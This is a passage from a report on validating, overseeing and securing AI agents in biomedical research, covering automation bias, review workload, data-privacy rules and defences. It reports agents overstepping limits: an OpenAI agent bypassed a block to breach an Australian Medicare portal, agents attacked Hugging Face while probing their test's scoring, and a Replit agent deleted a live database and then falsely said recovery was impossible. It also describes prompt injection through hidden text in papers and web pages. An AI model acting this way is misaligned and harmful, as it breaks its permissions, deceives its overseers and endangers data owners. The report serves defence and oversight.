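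Few laboratories could do 300 such experiments to measure an agent's reliability. Laboratories can instead measure it with computational tests and save experiments for the most important ideas. It would still be worth testing a few proposals that the agent ranked low, without telling the experimenters which ones they are. A laboratory that tests only high-ranked proposals can't find out whether the low-ranked ones do just as well, which would make the ranking useless.

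Evidence from complete cycles of hypothesis, test and revision is still limited. Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that ran such cycles autonomously, mostly in computational research. Seven only repeated computations mechanically, and an eighth relied on its developers' claims. The only one with an external check inside the cycle was built before language-model agents existed.

### What a study of an agent should report

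Reporting standards for studies of agents are still only proposals. Ang and colleagues propose THREAD-Bio, a framework that links each biological claim to the original question, the data, the agent's actions and decisions, the results, the evidence for and against the claim, and the people who approved it. A reader could use this record to find out who approved a change to a quality threshold and whether the conclusion depended on it. The framework doesn't require developers to disclose the model's private reasoning.

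Pham and Hy, who reviewed 109 systems, propose five stages of validation:

- the system produces an illustrative output;
- it carries out the analysis;
- others have enough information to replay the computation;
- researchers evaluate the result scientifically, for example against a benchmark or expert judgement;
- researchers test the system's output in a new experiment.

A system must meet the requirements of every earlier stage to reach a later one. An agent whose proposed drug works on cells would therefore not reach the last stage if nobody could replay its analysis. This is strict but reasonable, because the experiment confirms that the drug works, while the replayable record helps show what the agent contributed. Pham and Hy found that planning and tool use had advanced faster than replayability and testing by outsiders.

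Researchers should also disclose how many runs they did and how they chose the ones they describe. Ding and colleagues looked for seven features in published systems, including the selection of results. Only 38% of the 24 systems they could assess had a reported method for checking that a finding was new.

### Monitoring and revalidation

Validation applies to a particular version of an agent doing a particular job, and both can change. Of the 113 sources behind VITAL, 98 discussed changes in a model's behaviour over time.

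Burugupalli and colleagues recommend logging every run and tracking how often people edit, override, reject or abandon the agent's work. If staff make fewer corrections, the agent may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking its work properly.

Regular spot checks can help to detect errors. If a laboratory thoroughly checks 20 randomly chosen outputs a month and 5% of outputs contain an error, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. It could also rerun the agent every week on a few datasets with known answers, which might reveal an unannounced change to the agent.

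Some changes should trigger revalidation even if the agent seems to be working well. Burugupalli and colleagues' triggers include material changes to the model, its instructions, tools, data sources, permissions or intended use. For the hospital laboratory, a new sequencing machine would count, and so would deciding to use the agent's gene lists to select patients for a trial. The amount of retesting can depend on the change. A new font in the report needs hardly any, while a new model should go through the whole set of tests.

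A newer model can do worse on a particular job even if it is better overall. On BixBench3, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41 and the older Opus 4.8 scored 0.46, partly because Opus 5 put some output files in the wrong format on three tasks. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the result may have been due to chance, but a wrongly formatted file could still break the next step of a workflow. A laboratory should therefore ask its supplier for a fixed model version and advance notice of any change. It can then run both versions on the same tests and keep using the old one until the new one passes. If the supplier withdraws the old version first, people should take over the work or check every output until testing is complete.

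## Can human reviewers catch what an agent gets wrong?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's errors but miss many, especially when the output looks finished and nothing has visibly failed. They catch more when they see the work at the right moment and can check the evidence quickly. A laboratory that relies on human review therefore needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss.

### Four forms of oversight

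The closest form of oversight is for a researcher to approve every step. *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues, 2026) describes a bioinformatics platform that works roughly this way. A language model suggests tools, steps and settings, while the researcher refines the workflow and interprets the intermediate results. This gives the researcher a lot of control but saves relatively little time. Someone who has approved forty sensible steps also may not read the next one properly.

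With checkpoints, the agent works alone between set points where a person reviews its work. AstraZeneca's system for analysing patient data, an example from Burugupalli and colleagues, needs approval for its research question, definition of the patient group, analysis plan and final report.

A person can also watch a run and intervene when something looks wrong. This works only if the person can keep up, but an agent may do more in a minute than a person can understand in ten.

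The last option is to audit a random sample of finished work, as in a laboratory's monthly spot checks. Auditing takes little time, but it can't prevent harm from an output that someone has already used. It suits work that people can still correct afterwards.

Most agents in use depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of those systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

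### Checkpoints that come too early or too late

Burugupalli and colleagues judge human review by whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm. The position of a checkpoint affects whether the reviewer does. In the earlier example, an agent screening patients for a drug trial treated a missing kidney test as a normal result. Suppose this agent searches a hospital's records and then emails invitations to the patients it selects.

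A checkpoint before the search is too early to catch the agent's mistake, because the agent hasn't made it yet and the reviewer sees and approves the correct criteria. If the review happens after the agent has sent 400 invitations, the reviewer may spot the mistake but can't unsend the emails.

The checkpoint should come after the agent has drawn up the list and before it sends anything. The list should give each patient's kidney result and its date, because a reviewer can't check eligibility from names marked "eligible" alone. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the emails and enough time to check the list, since ten minutes for 400 patients allows only a second and a half each. Simple software could help by putting patients with missing results at the top.

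### Experts often accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers often measure it by planting errors in AI advice and counting how many people act on them.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The physicians read 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with each error adequately. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts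 safe.

Training in AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

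The trial had no group without AI, so part of this difference may come from the absence of good advice. But wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Experience helps reviewers somewhat in catching an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

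Pathologists appear to have done much better in two recent studies. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. With the AI's help, pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of readings and became less accurate in 0.6%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above a threshold. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

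However, both percentages are shares of all readings, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI in the second study was wrong a fifth of the time, for example, the experts followed it into an error in about a third of those cases. The first study is still good evidence that an accurate AI can do far more good than harm, even if people sometimes follow it too readily.

People may also check more carefully when the work matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to check anything, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks from their own field. A biologist checking an analysis of her own experiment may therefore catch more than the physicians did, whose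 answers affected no real patients.

### Silent errors in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to reviewing an agent's data analysis. In the study, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread the evidence of a defect.

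Rerunning a script to see whether it finishes is a generic check. If the agent has merged two files of patient data, counting the patients before and after the merge is more useful because it shows whether any have disappeared.

People were also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, in an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on reducing over-reliance. Explanations can make it worse, although they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. For instance, a reviewer could write down which patients to exclude and which statistical test to use before opening the agent's analysis.

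### What happens when errors become rare?

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 3% are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The reviewer stops 18 of the 30 wrong outputs and lets 12 through. At six minutes per output, the review takes 100 hours, or more than five hours for each error caught. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the 970 good outputs, about 49 good outputs will be rejected along with the 18 wrong ones.

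The starting figures of a 60% catch rate and a 3% error rate may both be optimistic. The physicians in Biro's study caught far fewer errors than that, and agents make more on some tasks. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* tested AI-assisted extraction of data from published studies and found that an average of 13.35% of the extracted items were incorrect, while others were incomplete or missing. At that rate, about 133 of 1,000 items would be incorrect, and a reviewer who caught 60% of them would miss about 53.

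A better agent makes fewer errors but may also make its reviewers less careful. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on vigilance, which finds that people get worse at detecting a signal the rarer it is and the longer they watch for it. The table shows how many wrong outputs in 1,000 would get through at different catch rates.

| Outputs that are wrong | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 30% | Reviewer catches 10% |
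|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | 21 | 27 |
| 2% | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| 1% | 4 | 7 | 9 |

A modest improvement in the agent can let more errors through if reviewers then catch a smaller share of them. If the agent's error rate falls from 3% to 2% but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, 14 errors get through per 1,000 outputs instead of 12. At an error rate of 1%, at most 10 would get through even if nobody reviewed anything, so a large enough improvement can't have this effect. These counts don't measure how serious the errors are, though, and the ones that remain may be the hardest to notice.

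Drug manufacturers face the same problem. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, the consultant Andy Greenberg tells his interviewer, O'Connell, that complacency is "a predictable response to a tool that usually gets things right".

A laboratory can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing known errors into the work they review and removing them afterwards. This also makes errors less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%.

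### Does checking use up the time saved?

Suppose a task takes a researcher 10 hours. With an agent, the researcher spends half an hour specifying the task and 3 hours reviewing the result. One time in five, the result needs 8 hours of repairs, which adds 1.6 hours on average. The average total is 5.1 hours, so the agent saves 4.9. If the review takes 9 hours, the average total is 11.1 hours and the researcher loses 1.1. The agent saves time only if the review takes less than 7.9 hours.

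A researcher under pressure will be tempted to shorten the review. Reducing it from three hours to half an hour would raise the apparent saving to 7.4 hours, but that figure leaves out the errors the researcher then misses. If the hasty review adds a 5% chance of starting a pointless 100-hour experiment, it wastes five hours on average to save two and a half.

Reviewers can check output quickly when they have something definite to compare it with. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which researchers extracted data from clinical trial publications. With AI suggestions to check, they took 83 seconds per item instead of 114, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports that AI help cut the time needed to screen papers by 44.2%. Each study had only two participants,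 so these figures are very rough.

Reviewing a draft can take much longer when it requires knowledge of the context. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that researchers led by a team at Dartmouth analysed more than 146,000 messages between patients and physicians and found that AI drafts often missed clinical context. Editing a draft could take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to C4TBH. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts did not consistently save time across studies, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. A laboratory should therefore time its reviewers rather than ask them whether the agent saves time.

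Unwanted output also adds to reviewers' burden. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, possibly because the second gave better signs of which answers were doubtful.

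### When agents produce more than people can review

Some of the best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from software development. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

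The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

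Reviewers kept doing careful work after the volume of code increased, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. But their capacity for careful review didn't grow with the volume, so most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is only mildly reassuring for biomedical research, because faulty software often crashes or annoys its users, whereas a wrong list of genes can look plausible for years. He and colleagues also caution that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that a company with unlimited spending on AI tools isn't typical. Developers chose how much to use AI, and the study's more conservative estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46.

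*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human review of public code from AI developers tended to decline as signs of automation increased. The difference in review between AI-written and other changes disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain much of it.

A laboratory can avoid this problem by limiting how much work its agent starts. If two scientists can each properly review three analyses a week, the agent should start no more than six a week.

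### Could delegation erode the skills that review needs?

Reviewing an analysis takes many of the same skills as doing one. Hosseini and colleagues worry that researchers who hand over their routine work will lose these skills just as research guidelines increasingly require them to verify AI output. Senior researchers learned the basics by doing the work manually, a chance trainees may not get if agents take over the entry-level jobs. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors but deprives them of the experience they need when the automation fails.

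The mammogram study supports part of this argument, because the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but it doesn't show that using AI makes people less skilled. Hosseini and colleagues cite a survey of 1,018 researchers in which 82% were less satisfied with their work because AI left their skills underused. Both numbers match those in a 2024 preprint about a materials laboratory. MIT disavowed that preprint in May 2025 because it had no confidence in the data, so the numbers deserve little weight. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes similar fears about trainee doctors, based largely on opinion and survey papers.

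Better evidence would come from testing researchers' ability to find errors without AI, before and after a year of working with agents, and comparing them with colleagues who hadn't used agents.

The main reply is that agents free people's time for work that requires judgement. Hosseini and colleagues cite ORGANA, a laboratory agent that can clean electrodes overnight, which otherwise takes a researcher up to six hours. Chemists probably lose little by no longer cleaning electrodes, just as scientists lost little when they stopped using slide rules.

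This reply is convincing for electrode cleaning but less so for data analysis. Deciding which samples to exclude may be routine for an experienced analyst, but it's also how a trainee learns to recognise bad data. The time saved isn't necessarily spent on judgement either. At the software company, much of it seems to have gone into producing more code.

As a compromise, trainees could analyse one in five datasets themselves before seeing the agent's version. This would keep them in practice and give the laboratory an independent analysis to compare with the agent's. If each analysis takes 10 hours, this adds an average of two hours per dataset, or about 40% of the 4.9 hours saved in the earlier example. The extra time seems reasonable because it trains people who can check the agent later.

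### Can AI review the work instead?

AI reviewers can read everything and don't get tired. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o took 3.5 hours to extract data from 11 papers, which took people about 25 to 30 hours. This is a good use of a second model because the second model works from the original papers, not from the agent's report.

AI reviewers can also help people decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models, each from a different family, had rated the recommendation. This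 group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw both pieces of information, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even an imperfect AI checker makes a system safer, because the checker's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. This is plausible for errors that people miss because they are tired, but less so for errors that are hard for anyone to notice.

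In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 outputs were wrong. If an AI reviewer catches 60% of them first, 12 remain. A person who then catches 60% of those leaves about five. But if the remaining errors are the ones that are hard to spot and the person catches only a quarter of them, nine remain. The person may also check less carefully because an AI has already approved the work.

An AI reviewer may make the same errors as the agent, and a second copy of the same model probably would. A model from a different company should help, but the two will have learned from much of the same text. Ordinary software is a better choice for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a compound's identifier matches its name.

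AI reviewers also create extra work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a laboratory should measure its false alarms and the errors it misses. The test should include mistakes the laboratory's own agent has made, since an AI reviewer built on a similar model is especially likely to miss those.

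## What can go wrong when an agent has access to data, tools and networks?

An agent with access to data, tools and networks can send patient records to an outside company, follow instructions hidden in a web page, delete original data or enter a system that nobody meant it to use. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government health portal. Institutions can reduce these risks by restricting the agent's accounts, software and network connections. Written instructions also help, but not if the agent misreads or ignores them.

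### What an agent needs to be useful

An agent needs data it can interpret. Suppose a hospital's file records smoking as 0, 1, 2 or 9. People who work with the file know that 9 means "unknown", but an agent without the codebook might treat those patients as the heaviest smokers. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark built from recent biomedical papers, requires agents to download public data, read the codebooks, and merge and recode the records themselves. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, note that agents querying health records must understand how the database is organised, and that a faulty query can select the wrong patients.

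The experts interviewed by Burugupalli and colleagues considered agents most suitable for processes that are already structured, observable and governed. A laboratory with unclear file names would therefore do well to label its data properly before buying an agent. This would be worthwhile even without an agent, because new staff need the same labels.

The agent also needs connections to databases and notebooks, a login account, computing power and a log of what it does, and each of these creates a risk.

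| What the agent needs | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | It sends identifiable records to an outside company | A copy with only the necessary columns, kept where the data agreement allows |
| A database connection | It changes or deletes records | Read-only access |
| An electronic notebook | It overwrites an original observation | Permission to add entries but not to edit old ones |
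| Papers and web pages | It follows a hidden instruction | No confidential data in the same session |
| An account | It opens another project's files | A separate account that expires when the task ends |
| Computing power | It fills the cluster with pointless jobs | Limits on jobs, running time and storage |
| A log | The log itself exposes patient data | Redaction, restricted access and a deletion date |

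### Legal limits on patient and genomic data

The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle identifiable patient records for them. A hospital can release such records for research if the patients authorise it in writing, or if an IRB or privacy board waives that requirement. If an outside company handles identifiable records on the hospital's behalf, the hospital generally needs a contract requiring the company to protect them. A researcher who pastes clinical notes into a personal chatbot account has no such contract.

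HIPAA doesn't cover de-identified data. One way to de-identify a dataset is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, medical record numbers and most dates. A hospital can also share a "limited data set", which keeps some dates and locations, under a data-use agreement that requires the recipient not to identify or contact the patients.

An agent could break such an agreement without anyone asking it to. For example, a researcher might ask why one patient's results are so unusual. The agent could search the web for the patient's rare diagnosis, town and admission date, and find a newspaper article that names the patient. An agent working on a limited data set should therefore have no web access.

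The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health and genetic data in special categories, which organisations may use only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent or research with legal safeguards. An institution that replaces names with codes must still follow the regulation if it can link the codes to people. It needs a contract with any company that processes the data for it, and a further legal basis for sending the data outside the European Economic Area. The GDPR also requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. An agent that opens every file in a folder to find out what is there can easily break this rule, so the institution should decide beforehand which files go in the folder.

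Confidentiality also matters for data that aren't about patients. sodascience's *Using LLMs with your data*, a guide for researchers, classifies published papers as generally safe to use with any language-model service. For unpublished research and draft manuscripts, it recommends tools that the institution provides or controls.

### May an agent send controlled genomic data to an outside model?

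Suppose a university researcher has permission from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to use a controlled-access dataset containing the genomes and diagnoses of 5,000 people. She wants an agent to test whether a gene variant is more common in people with kidney disease. The agent's software runs on the university's computers, but the language model runs on an outside company's servers.

The agent sends the result of each tool call back to the model, and so to the company that runs it. A researcher might not realize that data are leaving the university, because she doesn't upload a file. If the agent displays the first five rows of a table at each of 12 steps, it can send the company up to 60 rows of data about individual people. An error message can also contain a value from a patient's record.

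NIH's terms rule out sending controlled-access genomic data to an ordinary outside AI service. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) treats sharing such data with public AI tools through prompts as a violation of the data-use agreement, and gives third-party tools as an example. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data*, researchers may pass the data only to people or organisations named in their access request. A company's promise not to store the data or train on them doesn't solve the problem, because the company has still received them.

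The researcher has several alternatives:

| Set-up | Does it fit NIH's terms? |
|---|---|
| The agent sends rows or error messages to a company's ordinary service | No |
| The company's model runs inside a secure cloud environment named in the access request | Possibly, but she should get NIH's written approval first |
| An openly available model runs on the university's approved computers | Yes in principle, if the approved project covers the analysis |
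| The outside model writes code using public documentation and invented data, and the researcher runs it on the real data | Yes, as long as nothing from the real data goes back to the model |

The last set-up is cheap but takes discipline. When the code fails, the researcher has to reproduce the error on invented data rather than paste in the real error message. She also has to check the agreement before sending intermediate results back for interpretation, because NIH restricts data derived from the dataset as well as the dataset itself.

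Running a model locally preserves the agent's full working cycle. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a benchmark for bioinformatics agents, anticipates powerful agents that laboratories can run themselves under strict privacy constraints. The laboratory would have to pay for the hardware and validate the model separately, since it is likely to be weaker than the best commercial ones. The computers must also be secure enough. Under NIH's updated security rules for controlled genomic data, institutions must attest that they meet the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171, according to a summary by COGR (2024), an association of US research institutions.

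Training a model on the data brings further restrictions. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and NIH classes a model developed from controlled-access data as a derivative of those data. Approved researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and must give it up when the project closes. If the agent's memory and logs contain genomic data, it would be sensible to delete them at the same time.

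These terms may change. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked how developers could prevent leaks while still sharing useful tools. The Federal Register (2025) published a draft of a broader policy on controlled-access data that December, and NIH (2026) took comments on it until 18 March. AMIA (2026), a health informatics association, urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. This seems the best long-term solution because the agent would run where the data is held, so researchers would have less reason to send the data elsewhere.

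### Leaks through searches, accounts and logs

An agent can reveal confidential information without sharing a file. For example, if a drug company's agent reads an internal report and then searches the web for "liver toxicity" together with the code name of an unannounced drug, the search provider gets a strong hint about the drug's safety problem. Several vaguer searches could together reveal as much. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites MosaicLeaks as a test for agents that work with both private company documents and the public web. The test contains 1,001 research tasks that link the two.

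*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) examines agents on the computing clusters that universities use for large analyses. An agent running under a researcher's account inherits whatever access the researcher exposes to it. Because researchers often belong to several projects, an agent that should be comparing tumour samples may be able to open an unrelated psychiatric study. If several agents work together, one might read protected data and another might send them to the company that supplies the model. Each log could look ordinary on its own, so a reviewer would need to examine the logs together.

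Logs can also leak data. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes 146 tasks that test for leaks through an agent's tool calls, memory, logs and outgoing messages. In the type of system it examines, the model may remove a password from its visible reply while the software still writes it unredacted to the log.

This creates a conflict between privacy and provenance. A reviewer needs a detailed trajectory to find out which patients an agent excluded, but it may contain the patients' data. A reasonable compromise is to log the code, file versions, patient counts and coded IDs, and keep the patients' values in the protected dataset. A reviewer with access to the dataset can rerun the code to see what the log leaves out.

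### Prompt injection from papers and web pages

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives as text both the researcher's request and the documents it reads, and can't always tell instructions from information. Suppose an agent is reviewing papers on a drug's side effects, and one web page contains hidden text telling AI systems to describe the drug as safe. The agent may treat this as part of its task. The researcher won't see the hidden text when she opens the page, and the agent's summary will look normal.

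In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, mostly in computer science, contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. *Security of Deep Research Agents* points out that any website owner could also benefit commercially from steering agents towards their own content. A reagent supplier, for instance, might want agents to recommend its products. The survey also cites a large-scale measurement in which most of the injected text on real web pages was invisible to human readers.

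Research agents are particularly exposed because their work requires reading unfamiliar documents. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about delegating research to agents, argues that current defences are weakest for papers, web pages and dataset documentation. It also warns that the effects won't be visible in the finished paper, and that most current systems don't keep provenance logs detailed enough to detect them.

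Measured success rates vary enormously:

- *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes SafeSearch, a 2026 test that added one unreliable website to an agent's real search results. Across 300 test cases, the highest success rate for any set-up was 90.5%, and false information that was hard to verify was the most dangerous kind.
- *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of general-purpose agents, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to an AI judge, or 15.4% according to fixed rules.
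- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model.

The rates differ partly because the tests measure different things. SafeSearch also counts ordinary misinformation, which can fool an agent without giving it any instructions. In the competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. The 90.5% is also the worst result, while INFUSE's 19.6% is an average. None of these figures estimates how often a laboratory's agent will come across an attack.

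A low success rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 39%. In the competition, a model's family and training method mattered more than its general capability, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

*MPIB* (2026), a medical test with 9,697 cases, measures how often an attack leads to advice that could seriously harm a patient. This is more informative than a plain success rate, which also counts harmless attacks, such as getting an agent to write in capital letters. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that medical agents were generally more vulnerable to harmful instructions given directly by a user than to text planted in documents or tool results. A hospital therefore needs to control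 who can give its agent instructions, as well as what the agent reads.

However, *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which mapped 557 studies, found that researchers evaluated safety less consistently than task performance. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert assessments.

### Defences against prompt injection

One defence is software that looks for suspicious text. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) notes that some detectors flag the whole record, so the agent gives no answer about that patient. Too many false alarms would make an agent useless for screening a hospital's records.

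*The Model Knows Better* tests another approach for medical agents, in which a checker compares each interpretation with the patient's observations and with medical knowledge. In one example, the checker accepts that a detectable viral load puts a newborn at high risk and rejects a planted note. This approach is promising for established medicine, but in research the checker could reject a genuine discovery that conflicts with the model's existing knowledge.

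A stronger protection is to limit the harm a successful injection can do. The most dangerous agents can read untrusted text, see private data and send information out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A laboratory can avoid this combination by having one agent search the literature without access to patient data and another analyse the patient data without access to the internet.

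The literature agent should pass on its findings in a fixed format, such as a list of gene names with supporting papers, because free text could carry a hidden instruction. Dividing the work between agents won't prevent every error, since a misleading paper could still lead the agent to list the wrong gene. But the person who checks the list can look up the paper, and no patient's data will have left the institution.

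### Deleted and overwritten data

An agent can destroy data even when no one is attacking the system. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit afterwards began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

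Lemkin's instruction failed because the agent still had permission to delete the database. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion. The agent also made a false statement about recovery, so the person in charge should know how to restore the data without asking the agent.

Ordinary software can cause the same kind of accident on a larger scale. In December 2021, a faulty backup program deleted about 77 terabytes of research data from a Kyoto University supercomputer. The loss affected 14 research groups, and some of the data could not be recovered. An AI agent that can delete files across many projects, as this program could, poses the same risk to a laboratory.

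Overwriting a file can be harder to notice than deleting it. *BioAgent Bench* found that even leading agents, which usually completed standard analyses, sometimes chose files by superficial features and checked their inputs poorly. Such an agent could normalise a table of gene activity and save the result under the original file's name. The file would still open and look fine, but the raw measurements would be gone. If the laboratory keeps each nightly backup for seven days and notices the error after ten, every remaining backup will contain the wrong version.

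The safeguards are inexpensive. The agent should read the originals from a folder it can't change and write its results to another. The laboratory should keep at least one long-term backup that the agent's account can't reach, and occasionally practise restoring it. If a task requires deleting files, the agent can move them to a holding folder and leave the deletion to a person.

### The Medicare breach and other incidents of 2026

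On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that researchers typically use for aggregated statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the site blocked its access to certain information, it bypassed the restriction.

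The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had found no evidence of a broader compromise of its network, although investigations were continuing.

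The government's own systems did not detect the breach, and reporting was slow. OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, and told the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the news to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard after nine days.

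OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July. METR, which evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a report by the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, gives a second-hand account, with few details, of a similar incident in May, in which Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies during a security test.

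### How far do these incidents apply to a research institution?

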